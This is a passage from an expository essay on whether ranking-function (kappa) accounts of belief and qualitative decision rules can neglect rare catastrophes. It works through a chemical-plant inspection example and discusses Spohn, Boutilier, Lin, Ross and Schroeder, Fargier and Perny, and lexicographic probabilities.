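# Whether ordinal ranking of belief and decision rules can neglect rare catastrophic outcomes

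## Ranks, probabilities and expected utility

A ranking function grades the ways the world might be by how firmly someone disbelieves them. The grades are whole numbers, with 0 for whatever the person does not disbelieve, 1 for what they disbelieve mildly, and higher numbers for firmer disbelief. Much of its appeal is that it contains no probabilities, since people can often say that something is unlikely, or very unlikely, when they could not put a figure on it. Philosophers use ranking functions to describe beliefs and changes of belief, and computer scientists have used them in programs for diagnosis and decision making. The usual way to take account of a rare disaster in a decision is to multiply its enormous harm by its tiny probability. An agent that only ranks possibilities has no probability to multiply by, so it might leave disasters out of its plans simply because it disbelieves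 in them. Whether it can do so depends on which of several decision rules it uses with the ranking.

### Worlds, acts and expected utility

A possible world is one complete way things could turn out, or at least complete enough for the decision at hand. A proposition is a set of worlds, the ones in which it is true. An act leads to some outcome in each world: running a chemical plant leads to an ordinary day's production in one world and to an explosion in another. A utility function u attaches a number to each outcome according to how good it is, with losses as negative numbers. If P gives the probability of each world w, the expected utility of an act f is

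EU(f) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × u(f(w)),

and the standard rule is to choose an act for which this sum is highest.

Under this rule, if a loss becomes half as probable and twice as large, its contribution to the sum stays the same. Every possible loss therefore enters the calculation, though many are too improbable to change the result. Spohn (2017), who invented the rival account of uncertainty, nonetheless calls standard decision theory "the unmatched paradigm" in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*. Expected utility is therefore a natural yardstick for the other rules, even for someone who doubts that it handles very small probabilities correctly.

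### The laws of ranking functions

Suppose the chemical plant has a relief valve, which is either sound or stuck. If it is stuck the plant may explode. The operator's ranks, written κ (kappa), might be these:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| Valve sound, no explosion | 0 |
| Valve stuck, no explosion | 1 |
| Valve stuck, explosion | 2 |
| Valve sound, explosion | ∞ |

The infinite rank stands for what the operator regards as impossible. Three laws govern such a function.

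1. At least one world has rank 0.
2. κ(A or B) = min(κ(A), κ(B)).
3. κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A), provided κ(A) is finite.

The first law is a consistency requirement, because one of the worlds has to be the real one and so nobody can sensibly disbelieve them all. Under the second law, a proposition's rank is the lowest rank among the worlds where it is true. "The valve is stuck" is true in a world of rank 1 and a world of rank 2, so its rank is 1, and "the plant explodes" has rank 2. The third law defines conditional ranks. The rank of an explosion given a stuck valve is 2 − 1 = 1, so an operator who becomes certain that the valve is stuck should disbelieve in the explosion one grade less firmly than before. The law can be rearranged as κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B given A), which is fairly intuitive, because to accept both A and B one has to overcome one's disbelief in A and then whatever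 disbelief in B remains once A is granted.

In *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, the 1988 paper that introduced ranking theory, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn compares propositions to teams of possible worlds. A team's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, whereas its rank is the rank of its most plausible member.

Ranks can also be used to define plain belief. An agent believes A when κ(not A) is above 0, meaning that it disbelieves the negation. A rank of 0 for A is not enough, because not A can also have rank 0, in which case the agent suspends judgement. The operator above believes that there will be no explosion, because the explosion has rank 2. If the operator believes A and believes B, it also believes "A and B", because the rank of the negation, "not A or not B", is the smaller of two positive numbers. High probability does not carry over to conjunctions in this way.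 In a large lottery that one ticket will win, each ticket will very probably lose, but the claim that they will all lose is false.

Spohn also allows a threshold for belief above 0, so that an agent believes A only if κ(not A) exceeds some number z. The agent's beliefs still fit together logically, whatever z is. With z = 2, the operator now suspends judgement about whether the plant is safe, although the ranks have not changed.

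### Ranks as orders of magnitude

Comparing ranks with expected utility requires relating ranks to probabilities, usually by treating a rank as an exponent. A world of rank κ is assumed to have a probability of about C × ε^κ, where ε is a small positive number and C is a constant of ordinary size. *Fast Belief Update Using Order-of-Magnitude Probabilities* (2013) makes this precise by letting the probability of each world be a polynomial in ε, such as α, βε or γε². The rank of a proposition A is then the lowest n for which P(A)/ε^n has a nonzero limit as ε approaches zero.

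The laws follow from algebra. The sum of two probabilities of different orders, Cε^m and Dε^n with m smaller than n, is ε^m × (C + Dε^(n−m)). As ε shrinks to 0, the second term in the bracket goes to 0, so the sum has order m, the smaller of the two exponents. Multiplying the two probabilities gives CDε^(m+n), so the exponents add. When one is divided by the other, the exponents subtract. Since the probabilities of all the worlds must sum to 1, at least one world must have order 0.

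| Probability | Rank |
|---|---|
| All worlds together have probability 1 | All worlds together have rank 0 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B exclude each other | κ(A or B) = min(κ(A), κ(B)) |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B given A) |
| P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A) | κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A) |
| A and B independent: probabilities multiply | A and B independent: ranks add |

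According to Spohn, this dictionary turns almost any theorem about probabilities into a theorem about ranks, but he denies that disbelief is just a very small probability. *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs* (2013), on planning under uncertainty, uses a looser interpretation, in which ranks 0, 1 and 2 mean roughly probable, improbable and very improbable. Wilson (2013), in *An Order of Magnitude Calculus*, gives the numbers a more exact meaning without needing to know ε. The agent imagines a particular event of small, unknown probability and calls that probability ε. Something of rank n is then as improbable, up to a constant factor, as n independent events of probability ε all happening.

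For a real plant, ε has to be an actual number. Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, assign a probability p the rank k for which

ε^(k+1) < p ≤ ε^k.

With ε = 0.01, any event with a probability above 1 in 100 has rank 0. Rank 1 covers probabilities from 1 in 100 down to just above 1 in 10,000, and rank 2 covers those from 1 in 10,000 down to just above 1 in a million. An explosion with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is therefore at the upper limit of rank 2. This agrees with the operator's ranks if the valve sticks with probability 1 in 100 and a stuck valve leads to an explosion with probability 1 in 100.

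An event's rank depends heavily on the choice of ε. The same explosion has rank 5 if ε is 0.2 and rank 1 if ε is 0.002. If ε is 0.00001, it has rank 0, and the operator does not disbelieve in it. Making ε as small as possible does not avoid the problem. The dictionary holds exactly only for an infinitesimal ε. For any ordinary ε, calculating with probabilities and then converting the answer to ranks can give a different result from converting first and calculating with ranks. Darwiche and Goldszmidt describe the tension that a smaller ε creates. It brings the two calculations closer together, but it also pushes more probabilities into rank 0, until the ranking conveys only that anything is possible.

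### Why "ordinal" is partly a misnomer

Spohn originally called ranking functions "ordinal conditional functions", after the ordinal numbers of set theory (0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by infinite ones), which the 1988 definition allows as values. The computer scientists Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl later began to call them ranking functions, and Spohn adopted the change. In measurement, however, "ordinal" describes a scale on which only the order of the numbers matters, so 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 50 are equivalent. Ranks are not ordinal in this sense, because the differences between them matter for both conditioning and independence. Wilson objects in a footnote to Pearl's phrase "ordinal belief ranking" for this reason.

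A bare ordering of worlds cannot show whether failures are independent. Suppose a plant has two valves, and each world in which just one of them sticks has rank 1. If the valves fail independently, the world in which both stick has rank 1 + 1 = 2. If that world has rank 3 instead, one valve's sticking makes it harder to believe that the other has stuck too. The worlds come in the same order in both cases, with no failure first, then either single failure, then the double failure. But at ε = 0.01, the probability of a double failure differs between the two cases by a factor of about a hundred, which matters a lot for accidents that need several things to go wrong at once.

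Spohn first tried to define conditioning without numbers. He sorted worlds into layers, from least to most disbelieved, and asked how the layers should change when the agent accepts some evidence A. One proposal puts every world in which A is true ahead of every world in which it is false, which treats the evidence as almost beyond doubt. Another moves only the least disbelieved A-worlds to the front, but then the agent drops A as soon as anything it had expected along with A turns out false. Both proposals also make it impossible in general to undo a change of belief, and both can give different results when two unrelated pieces of evidence arrive in a different order. Spohn therefore allowed empty layers, so that the distances between worlds count, and gave each piece of evidence a degree of firmness n. The worlds in which A is true shift together until the least disbelieved of them has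 rank 0, and the worlds in which A is false shift together until the least disbelieved of them has rank n. Distances within each group stay the same.

Suppose the operator reads a gauge and comes to believe, with firmness 1, that the valve is stuck. The world with a stuck valve and no explosion goes from rank 1 to 0, the explosion goes from 2 to 1, and the sound valve goes from 0 to 1. The operator now disbelieves in the explosion and the sound valve equally firmly. If the explosion had started at rank 3, it would have ended at 2, and the operator would disbelieve in it more firmly than in the sound valve, even though the original order of the worlds was the same.

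All this requires ranks to be meaningful as numbers. In *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, Hild and Spohn (2008) reconstruct an agent's ranking function, up to a multiplicative constant, from how its beliefs respond to successive contractions. A contraction gives up a belief without adopting its opposite. Ranks are then on a ratio scale, like lengths, with a fixed zero and a free choice of unit. In the handbook entry *Ranking Theory*, Huber calls this a ratio scale "at best", because even the choice of 0 as the threshold for disbelief is somewhat arbitrary. He also suggests a way to fix the unit, by counting how many independent, minimally reliable sources it would take to make the agent give up its disbelief. On the order-of-magnitude reading, the free choice of unit corresponds to the free choice of ε, since doubling every rank and replacing ε with its square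 root leaves every probability unchanged.

A bare plausibility ordering carries much less information than this, because it records only which worlds are more plausible than others. In the operator's case, it places the explosion behind the other two live possibilities whether the explosion's rank is 2 or 20. At ε = 0.01, those ranks correspond to probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10^40. Some decision rules use only such an ordering, so they cannot treat the two cases differently.

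### The plant example

Suppose the operator can either run the plant as it is, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that it explodes, or order an inspection that removes the danger but results in a loss of 1. Losses are measured in units of utility, so a loss of 100 is a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1, with no further correction for risk aversion. If L is the loss from an explosion, running the plant has an expected utility of −L/10,000, and inspecting has an expected utility of −1.

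| Loss from an explosion | Expected loss from running | Cost of inspecting | Better act by expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | Run |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | Neither; the operator is indifferent |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | Inspect |

The explosion has the same probability, and so the same rank, in every row, and only the loss varies. Any rule that recommends the same act in all three rows must therefore disagree with expected utility in at least one of them. A rule that always recommends running the plant accepts an expected loss of 100 to save 1. A rule that always recommends inspection spends 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.01, which is a far smaller mistake here but would add up for an operator with many such choices to make.

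Ranks are precise enough to settle the outer rows of this example. Suppose the operator knows only the loss and that the explosion has rank 2 at ε = 0.01. The probability is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. With a loss of 100, the expected loss is at most 0.01, so running is better throughout that range. With a loss of 1,000,000, the expected loss is always above 1, so inspection is better throughout. Only the middle row becomes unclear, because its expected loss could be anywhere from just over 0.01 up to 1. So when a rank-based rule gets the million-unit explosion wrong, the cause is either how the rule uses the ranks or its inability to weigh them against the size of the loss.

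### Four senses of neglect

A rule could neglect the explosion in several senses. The crudest is exclusion, where the rule removes the world with the explosion before comparing the acts, so nothing that happens in that world can affect the choice, whether the loss is 100 or the whole city.

A rule can also use the explosion only to break ties, comparing the acts first in the more plausible worlds and considering the explosion only if they are equal there. In the plant example they are not equal, because inspecting costs 1 even when the valve is sound. If inspection were free, the explosion would determine the choice.

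A rule can also be indifferent to size. It may take the explosion into account but treat a loss of 1,000,000 the same as a loss of 100. Such a rule can still be very cautious. Someone who always guards against the worst possible outcome will pay for the inspection in every row of the table, because the explosion determines their choice regardless of its size.

Lastly, a rule may treat a single danger sensibly and still misjudge a large number of them, because the dangers do not accumulate. *RankPL* (2017), which presents a programming language based on ranking theory, lists this among the main differences between ranks and probabilities. It follows from the minimum law, under which the possibility that at least one of a thousand rank-2 dangers occurs still has rank 2.

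## Planning only for what is believed

The simplest way to decide with a ranking function is to plan only for what one believes. The operator ignores every world with a rank above 0 and picks the act that does best in the worlds that remain. In the plant example only one world remains, the one with a sound valve and no explosion. Running the plant brings a loss of 0 in that world and inspecting brings a loss of 1, so the operator runs the plant. The operator makes the same choice whether the loss from an explosion is 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 or any larger amount.

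Evidence of trouble doesn't necessarily change the decision. Suppose the operator becomes certain that the valve is stuck. The explosion's rank falls from 2 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 100, but the operator still ignores the explosion because its rank is above 0. If an explosion would cause a loss of 1,000,000, running the plant now has an expected loss of 10,000, yet the operator won't spend 1 on an inspection.

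The rule also gives no reason to take free precautions. If inspection cost nothing, both acts would have the same result in the one remaining world, so the rule would permit either. Yet inspecting would be at least as good as running in every possible world, and far better in the world with the explosion. This indifference is harder to excuse than the refusal to pay, because the operator gains nothing by ignoring the danger.

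### Raising the threshold

An obvious repair is to rule out fewer worlds. Spohn allows a stricter notion of belief, under which the operator rules out only worlds ranked above some threshold z. With z = 1, the operator also considers the world where the valve is stuck but there is no explosion. Running is better by 1 there too, so the choice doesn't change. With z = 2, the operator also considers the world with the explosion. Running then does better in two of the worlds and inspecting does better in the third, so the instruction to pick the act that does best no longer determines a choice.

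The operator then needs a further criterion, such as choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. But that criterion means inspecting even when the loss is only 100. Raising z from 1 to 2 therefore moves the operator from never inspecting to always inspecting, and no setting of z makes the choice depend on how bad the explosion would be.

A higher threshold also only moves the cut-off. If the explosion had rank 3, an operator with z = 2 would again exclude it. At ε = 0.01, rank 3 covers probabilities from 1 in a million down to just above 1 in 100 million, so a loss of 100 million would make the expected loss greater than 1 throughout that range. Likewise, for any finite threshold, some loss is large enough to make inspection the better act by expected utility while the rule still recommends running. If the operator removes the threshold and keeps every world of finite rank, the best-worst-outcome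 criterion leads them to guard against anything they regard as possible.

### Goals in the most normal worlds

The computer scientist Craig Boutilier gave planning of this kind a formal basis in *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994). Boutilier's agent ranks possible worlds by how normal they are and, separately, by how desirable they are. It infers what is normally true from what it knows, and its goals are whatever holds in the most desirable worlds that fit those default beliefs. The goals can change with circumstances, so a robot might aim to fetch coffee but switch to tea if it finds the coffee urn empty.

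Planning only for what is believed is sensible when the agent can change course after something goes wrong. The robot loses very little by assuming that the urn is full until it finds otherwise. This approach doesn't work for an explosion, because an operator who starts planning after observing one is too late.

Boutilier had practical reasons for doing without numbers, which he explains in a longer report, *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (1994). Putting a user's preferences on a numerical scale takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds, and twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million worlds. Boutilier expected users to rank worlds by normality and by preference, but not to say how magnitudes on one scale relate to those on the other, so he treated the two scales as incomparable. An agent with incomparable scales cannot judge whether an explosion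 is bad enough to matter despite being abnormal. Boutilier does show how to express more cautious strategies in the logic, including choosing the act with the best worst outcome, but these strategies don't protect against an explosion that the agent has already excluded.

Boutilier accepts that fields such as medical decision making need numerical methods. He confines himself mainly to single decisions and mentions trade-offs between utility and probability as a subject of continuing work. Tan and Pearl (1994), in *Qualitative Decision Theory*, were already trying to account for disasters. They refined their framework for conditional desires so that an agent could consider surprising worlds when their desirability was extreme.

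### How confident a belief has to be

The philosopher Hanti Lin proposes a more refined rule in *Foundations of Everyday Practical Reasoning* (2013). Lin starts from an ordinary piece of reasoning: it is Saturday, so the grocery store is open today and will be closed tomorrow, so let's go today. People who reason like this may not be certain that the store is open, but they believe it and act on that belief.

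Under Lin's rule, an agent prefers act a to act b if it believes that a does better, given that the two acts differ in value. It is indifferent only if it is sure that they are equally good. When inspection costs 1, running and inspecting differ in value in every world, and the operator believes that running does better. The operator therefore runs the plant however large the loss from an explosion, as before. If inspection is free, the acts differ only in the world with the explosion, where inspecting does better, so the operator inspects. Lin's agent can reach this answer because it keeps its conditional beliefs, including beliefs about what is best if something it disbelieves turns out to be true.

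Lin also works out when such preferences agree with expected utility. Let ΔU be the largest difference in utility between any two outcomes, and δU the smallest difference between two outcomes of unequal utility. In the least favourable case for a, it wins by only δU whenever it does better than b, and loses by ΔU whenever it does worse. Its expected utility is therefore sure to be higher if

P(a does better) × δU > P(b does better) × ΔU.

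This is the same as requiring

P(a does better, given that they differ) > ΔU / (ΔU + δU).

Lin proves that an agent's preferences over all possible acts never conflict with expected utility only if all its relevant conditional beliefs meet this threshold. The agent must also order the outcomes by their utility and be sure of something exactly when its probability is 1. In the plant example, ΔU is the loss L and δU is 1, so the odds that running the plant is better must exceed L to 1. If the probability of an explosion is 1 in 10,000, those odds are 9,999 to 1.

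| Loss from an explosion | Odds must exceed | Actual odds | Can the operator safely rely on the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 to 1 | 9,999 to 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 | 9,999 to 1 | No, by a hair |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 9,999 to 1 | No |

In the middle row, the two acts have equal expected utility, so a firm preference for running would already be a mistake. The odds against an explosion needed to justify running rise with the loss, while the explosion's rank depends only on the evidence and stays at 2. A fixed threshold for belief is therefore too low once the loss is large enough. At ε = 0.01, a threshold of 0 guarantees odds of 99 to 1 against whatever the operator disbelieves, and a threshold of 1 guarantees 9,999 to 1, but neither is enough for the million-unit explosion.

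If everyday reasoning leaves two acts non-comparable, Lin lets the agent resort to expected utility, or just pick one to save the effort of deliberating. But this happens when the agent lacks the relevant belief, as when it believes neither that running the plant does better nor that inspecting it does. An operator who believes that the plant is safe gets a definite recommendation to run it, and nothing in the rule prompts this operator to turn to expected utility, however large the possible loss.

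### Belief without near-certainty

One reply is that this asks too much of belief. People believe many things they would not stake their lives on, and nobody thinks this is inconsistent. The link between ranks and probabilities is exact only if disbelief means an infinitesimal probability, and Spohn rejects that as a description of belief. He would bet his life on an event whose probability was infinitesimally short of 1, "but not on most of my beliefs". Someone who says they believe a politician will win re-election can hesitate when a friend asks whether they *really* believe it, but their first answer was still correct.

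Spohn therefore recommends developing ranking theory and probability theory separately until someone finds a convincing account of how they are related. This protects ranking theory as an account of belief, since it includes no claim that a disbelieved explosion can be ignored. Spohn does not propose planning only for what is believed, and the decision rule he discusses uses ranks above 0.

Spohn's point that belief is compatible with a real chance of error makes the problem with the belief-only rule worse, because the worlds that the agent ignores can then contain a large part of the expected loss. If every disbelieved world had an infinitesimal probability and losses were finite, an agent that ignored all of those worlds would give up only an infinitesimal amount of expected utility. It could still wrongly skip free precautions, but it would make few other mistakes.

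### When high stakes override belief

If belief doesn't license every bet, there has to be some account of which ones it does. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe a pair of cases with the same structure as the plant example. Hannah has made three sandwiches and told Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right. In the first case, Sarah's friend Almira, who has no allergies, asks for almond butter, and Sarah gives her the sandwich on the right. In the second, Sarah's guest is her nephew Algernon, who would slightly prefer almond butter to tuna but for whom peanut butter would be fatal. Sarah can recognise the tuna by looking but can't tell the other two apart, so she gives him the tuna.

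Sarah's evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same both times. The tuna is like the inspection, a small sacrifice that removes a small risk of disaster. If Sarah planned only for what she believed after talking to Hannah, she would give Algernon the sandwich on the right.

Some philosophers explain the difference by saying that Sarah no longer has the belief when Algernon visits. On this view, which Ross and Schroeder call pragmatic credal reductivism, believing something just means being confident enough in it to act as if it were true, and the confidence required depends on what is at stake. They attribute one version to Brian Weatherson, on which an agent believes p if taking p as given would not change its preferences among the relevant acts. On this version, the operator believes the plant is safe when the possible loss is 100, because the operator prefers to run it whether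 or not its safety is taken as given. When the possible loss is 1,000,000, the operator does not believe the plant is safe, because the operator prefers to run it only if an explosion is ruled out. *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (Quanbeck and Worsnip, 2025) also uses a threshold for belief that practical factors can shift, though somewhat differently.

Ross and Schroeder prefer to treat belief as a default disposition. Someone who believes p automatically tends to treat p as true in reasoning, evaluating the options as they would if p were given. This disposition can fail to operate when the consequences of a mistake are especially salient. So Sarah can still believe what Hannah told her but decline to rely on it when Algernon is hungry. Julia Staffel draws a similar contrast between belief and confidence in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (2019). Someone who relies on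 a belief rules out the possibility that it is false, while someone who reasons with a high degree of confidence keeps that possibility open.

Even people who calculate expected utilities have to rule out some possibilities. Ross and Schroeder imagine Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. An express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2 but has an even chance of missing his stop, in which case he will pay a $5 fine. The cheaper train has an expected cost of $4.50, so he takes the express. His calculation leaves out the possibility that the fare has gone up, that the train is running late, or that someone will mug him on the way. He doesn't have time before the store closes to include everything to which he gives some probability.

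He also can't always start by reasoning about what to leave out. If that reasoning takes uncertain things for granted, he would have to reason about those first, and so on without end. Otherwise, it is as unmanageable as the calculation he was trying to avoid. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people need automatic dispositions to rely on some uncertain propositions, and that it must be possible to override these dispositions, because otherwise Sarah could endanger someone she has lunch with.

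### Noticing the stakes

In the world where the valve is sound and nothing explodes, the plant looks the same whether an explosion would have caused a loss of 100 or 1,000,000. An operator who considers only the results of each act in that world can't tell a low-stakes decision from a high-stakes one. To do so, the operator has to consider the world where the plant explodes, which the rule has already excluded.

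Pragmatic credal reductivism faces a serious problem if belief is supposed to save work. On Weatherson's definition, the operator believes that the plant is safe only if the possibility of an explosion makes no difference to the choice. Planning only for what is believed then gives the right answer. But to check that they have the belief, the operator must first compare the acts with the explosion included, which is the calculation that the belief was supposed to let them avoid.

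This difficulty is less serious for the default-disposition view, because an override need not involve much reasoning. Sarah believes that peanut butter would kill Algernon, which is true of the actual world even if he never eats any. That belief can make her stop and think before she has estimated how likely it is that Hannah mixed up the sandwiches. An operator can likewise believe that an explosion would destroy the plant while also believing that there won't be one. An agent's ordinary beliefs can therefore include some information about disbelieved worlds, so the difficulty isn't strictly circular.

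Whether the override is triggered should depend on both how bad the disaster would be and how firmly the agent disbelieves in it. The size of the possible loss can't be enough, since almost any act leads to disaster in some possible world. Almira might have an undiscovered allergy, and if that were enough to stop Sarah, she could never give anyone a sandwich. If an explosion has rank 2 at ε = 0.01 and an inspection costs 1, the override should do nothing at a loss of 100 but should stop the operator at a loss of 1,000,000. A rough comparison of two numbers would be enough, and is much less work than a full calculation of expected utility. But it requires scales of disbelief and loss that the agent can trade off against each other, which Boutilier's agent doesn't have. The agent would also have to give up the belief-only rule, at least while making the comparison.

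Lin faces the same question in a chapter of *Rationality*, edited by Hung and Lane (2017). He describes an agent with one system that plans from yes-or-no beliefs and a slower one that maximises expected utility. The first might handle grocery shopping and the second the choice of an investment. Lin proposes conditions on which beliefs can rationally accompany which probabilities, including that a believed proposition must have a probability above 1/2. These conditions don't depend on utilities, so under them the operator could believe that the plant is safe however bad an explosion would be. Protection against an explosion therefore has to come from switching to the slower system at the right moment. Lin leaves open when an agent should switch and how it could do so with little effort, and he knew of no work that had answered either question.

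An engineer could draw up in advance a list of disbelieved accidents that always call for an inspection. The operator could then follow the list without reasoning each time about whether to rely on a belief, which would stop the regress that worries Ross and Schroeder. The engineer would still have to weigh the accidents' ranks against their losses when writing the list. An accident the engineer never thought of would not be on the list, and it probably would not be salient to the operator either.

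## Rules that use unlikely outcomes only to break ties

An agent can keep disbelieved worlds in view and still never let them outweigh more plausible ones. *Decision-making Under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (2013) describes a rule of this kind for people who can give neither probabilities nor numerical utilities. They only have to say which outcomes are better and which events are more plausible. With ranks, the agent prefers act f to act g when

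κ(f does better) < κ(g does better),

since a lower rank means weaker disbelief. Worlds in which the two acts turn out equally well count for neither side. This is the likely dominance rule.

When inspection costs 1, running the plant does better in every world without an explosion. One of those worlds has rank 0, so "running does better" has rank 0. Inspecting does better only if the plant explodes, which has rank 2. The operator therefore runs the plant, whether the loss from an explosion is 100 or 1,000,000, as under the belief-only rule. If inspection is free, running does better in no world, so "running does better" has infinite rank and the operator inspects.

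With ranks, the likely dominance rule is almost the same as Lin's rule for everyday reasoning. An agent believes that f does better, given that the acts differ, exactly when "f does better" has a lower rank than "g does better". The two rules differ only when the ranks are equal, where Lin's agent finds the acts non-comparable and the likely dominance agent is indifferent.

That indifference can be strange. Suppose the operator suspends judgement about whether the plant will explode, so that "explosion" and "no explosion" both have rank 0. The operator is then indifferent between running the plant and paying 1 for an inspection, even if an explosion would cost 1,000,000. They are also indifferent between running the plant and paying 2 for the inspection, although they would rather pay 1 than 2.

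The rule also doesn't break every tie. Suppose the plant can make either paint or solvent tomorrow. The operator has no idea which will sell better, but making solvent carries a rank-2 risk of explosion and making paint carries none. "Paint does better" and "solvent does better" both have rank 0, because either product might sell better, so the operator is indifferent despite the risk of explosion. An unlikely disaster can affect the choice only when neither act does better in any more plausible world.

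### The axiom that removes the size of the loss

Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, place likely dominance in a wider family of "lifting rules". Under a lifting rule, an agent weakly prefers act f to act g when "f does at least as well as g" is at least as likely as "g does at least as well as f". The measure of likelihood could be a probability, a ranking or something else. They compare these rules to majority voting, with worlds as the voters and acts as the candidates, where a ballot shows which candidate a voter prefers but not by how much.

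To find out when someone must choose this way, Fargier and Perny start from the axioms that Leonard Savage used in 1954 to justify expected utility. Five of them matter here.

1. Order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes in some worlds, it makes no difference what those shared outcomes are.
3. Stable tastes: if the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also does so given any event that matters to it at all.
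4. Stable bets: if the agent would rather bet on A than on B, it would do so whatever the prize.
5. Non-triviality: the agent prefers some outcome to some other.

Someone who maximises expected utility satisfies all five, so none of them makes the size of a loss irrelevant. Fargier and Perny don't assume the order axiom, and they add an axiom called qualitative independence. It requires the preference between two acts to depend only on which of them, if either, does better in each world.

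Qualitative independence makes the size of the loss irrelevant. Running the plant does better than inspecting it if there is no explosion and worse if there is one, whether the loss is 100 or 1,000,000. An operator who runs the plant at the smaller loss and inspects it at the larger one, as expected utility requires, violates the axiom. Qualitative independence also makes two of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle and stable bets, redundant for an agent who has stable tastes and weakly prefers every act to itself. This is because changing the outcomes that two acts share, or the size of the prize in a bet, doesn't change how the acts compare in each state.

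An operator with ordinary betting preferences can't satisfy qualitative independence by inspecting in every case, so the axiom commits them to running the plant. Inspecting does better than running the plant if it would explode and worse if it wouldn't, just as a bet on an explosion does better than a bet against one if the plant explodes and worse if it doesn't. The axiom therefore requires an operator who pays for the inspection to prefer winning a prize if the plant explodes to winning the same prize if it doesn't. Nobody who believes the plant won't explode would choose that bet.

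Fargier and Perny prove that if an agent has stable tastes, can compare all certain outcomes, and weakly prefers every act to itself, then its preferences satisfy qualitative independence if and only if they follow a lifting rule. Anyone who wants only the ordering of outcomes within each world to count is therefore limited to lifting rules.

### Why transitivity leads towards ranks

The choice of likelihood measure still matters. Fargier and Perny give an example with three acts and three events, one of which must happen.

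| | If A happens | If B happens | If C happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act f | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Act g | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Act h | Worst | Best | Middle |

If each event has probability 1/3, f probably does better than g, g probably does better than h, and h probably does better than f. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, as majority preferences can in voting.

The table also shows how to avoid the circle. Act f does better than g if A or B happens, and g does better than h if A or C happens, but f does better than h only if A happens. So if "A or B" is more likely than C, and "A or C" is more likely than B, transitivity requires A alone to be more likely than "B or C". Probabilities of 1/3 each violate this condition. Ranks always meet it, because both assumptions can hold only if A has a lower rank than B and a lower rank than C, and the rank of "B or C" is the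 lower of those two. The condition also prevents less plausible events from adding up to a more plausible one.

Dubois, Fargier and Perny reach a general result of this kind in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*. If strict preference is transitive, the likelihood relation must be one of those that govern default reasoning, in which people draw conclusions that further information can overturn. These relations share a main property of possibility theory, which grades worlds from 0 to 1 and gives a proposition the highest grade among its worlds. Reversing the ranks, so that lower ranks become higher grades, produces such a grading.

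A lifting rule can use such a grading in two ways, and only one protects against a neglected danger when the protection is free. Suppose inspection costs nothing. The operator could compare the possibility of "running does at least as well" with that of "inspecting does at least as well". Both propositions are true in the normal world, so both get the top grade, and the operator is indifferent and may skip the inspection. The operator could instead compare their necessity, which is high when the negation has a low possibility. Inspecting does at least as well without exception, whereas running has an exception of rank 2, so the operator inspects. This second method is equivalent to the likely dominance rule. Dubois and colleagues show that if postulates of unanimity and anonymity are added, the rule must use a necessity measure. Unanimity is the idea that an act which does at least as well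 in every state should win.

### Why likelihood and loss need a common scale

Suppose one operator would lose 100 in an explosion and another would lose 1,000,000. Both would rather lose nothing than pay for an inspection, and would rather pay for an inspection than have an explosion. Both also consider an explosion less plausible than no explosion. Because these two orderings are the same for both operators, a decision rule that uses only the orderings must recommend the same choice to both.

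A longer list of outcomes could show that a loss of 1,000,000 is worse than a loss of 100, but the operator could not work out from either ordering how far down the list an outcome of rank 2 must be to justify guarding against it. Counting places on the list would not help, because the count depends on how many other outcomes someone happened to include.

Expected utility uses numbers to supply the missing information. In Fargier and Perny's illustration, two states are equally likely. Act f gives the best of four outcomes in one state and the worst in the other, while act g gives the second best and the third best. With utilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, f has an expected utility of 0.6 and g has 0.5. With utilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, f falls to 0.4 and g stays at 0.5. The better act changes even though the outcomes are ranked the same way both times.

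A rule that doesn't use averages can still have this sensitivity. Fargier and Perny next give one state a plausibility grade of 0.5 instead of 1, and apply a cautious rule that places plausibility and value on one scale. The agent prefers f if the four outcomes have values from 0.4 down to 0.1, and g if they have values from 0.9 down to 0.6. The states keep the same order of plausibility and the outcomes keep the same order of value. The only difference is that the outcomes' values have moved from below the less plausible state's grade of 0.5 to above it.

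Scales that can be compared in this way are commensurable. They need not be numerical. An operator could make them commensurable by answering questions such as "Is this loss bad enough to guard against at this degree of disbelief?" Without such an answer, knowing that the explosion has rank 2 rather than rank 20 doesn't help, because there is nothing to compare the rank with.

Lifting rules use only orderings, so they avoid the reversals in Fargier and Perny's examples. This is an advantage if the numbers would be guesswork, since two analysts who agree on the orderings will always reach the same recommendation. But relying only on orderings also prevents the operator from responding to a larger loss that leaves the orderings unchanged.

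### Consulting probabilities in order

A decision rule can take account of magnitudes and still use disasters only as tie-breakers. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) keep ordinary numerical utilities but replace the single probability distribution with a list of them. The agent first compares the acts' expected utilities under distribution p₁, moves on to p₂ only if they are equal, and so on down the list. The term "lexicographic" comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letters only when the first letters match.

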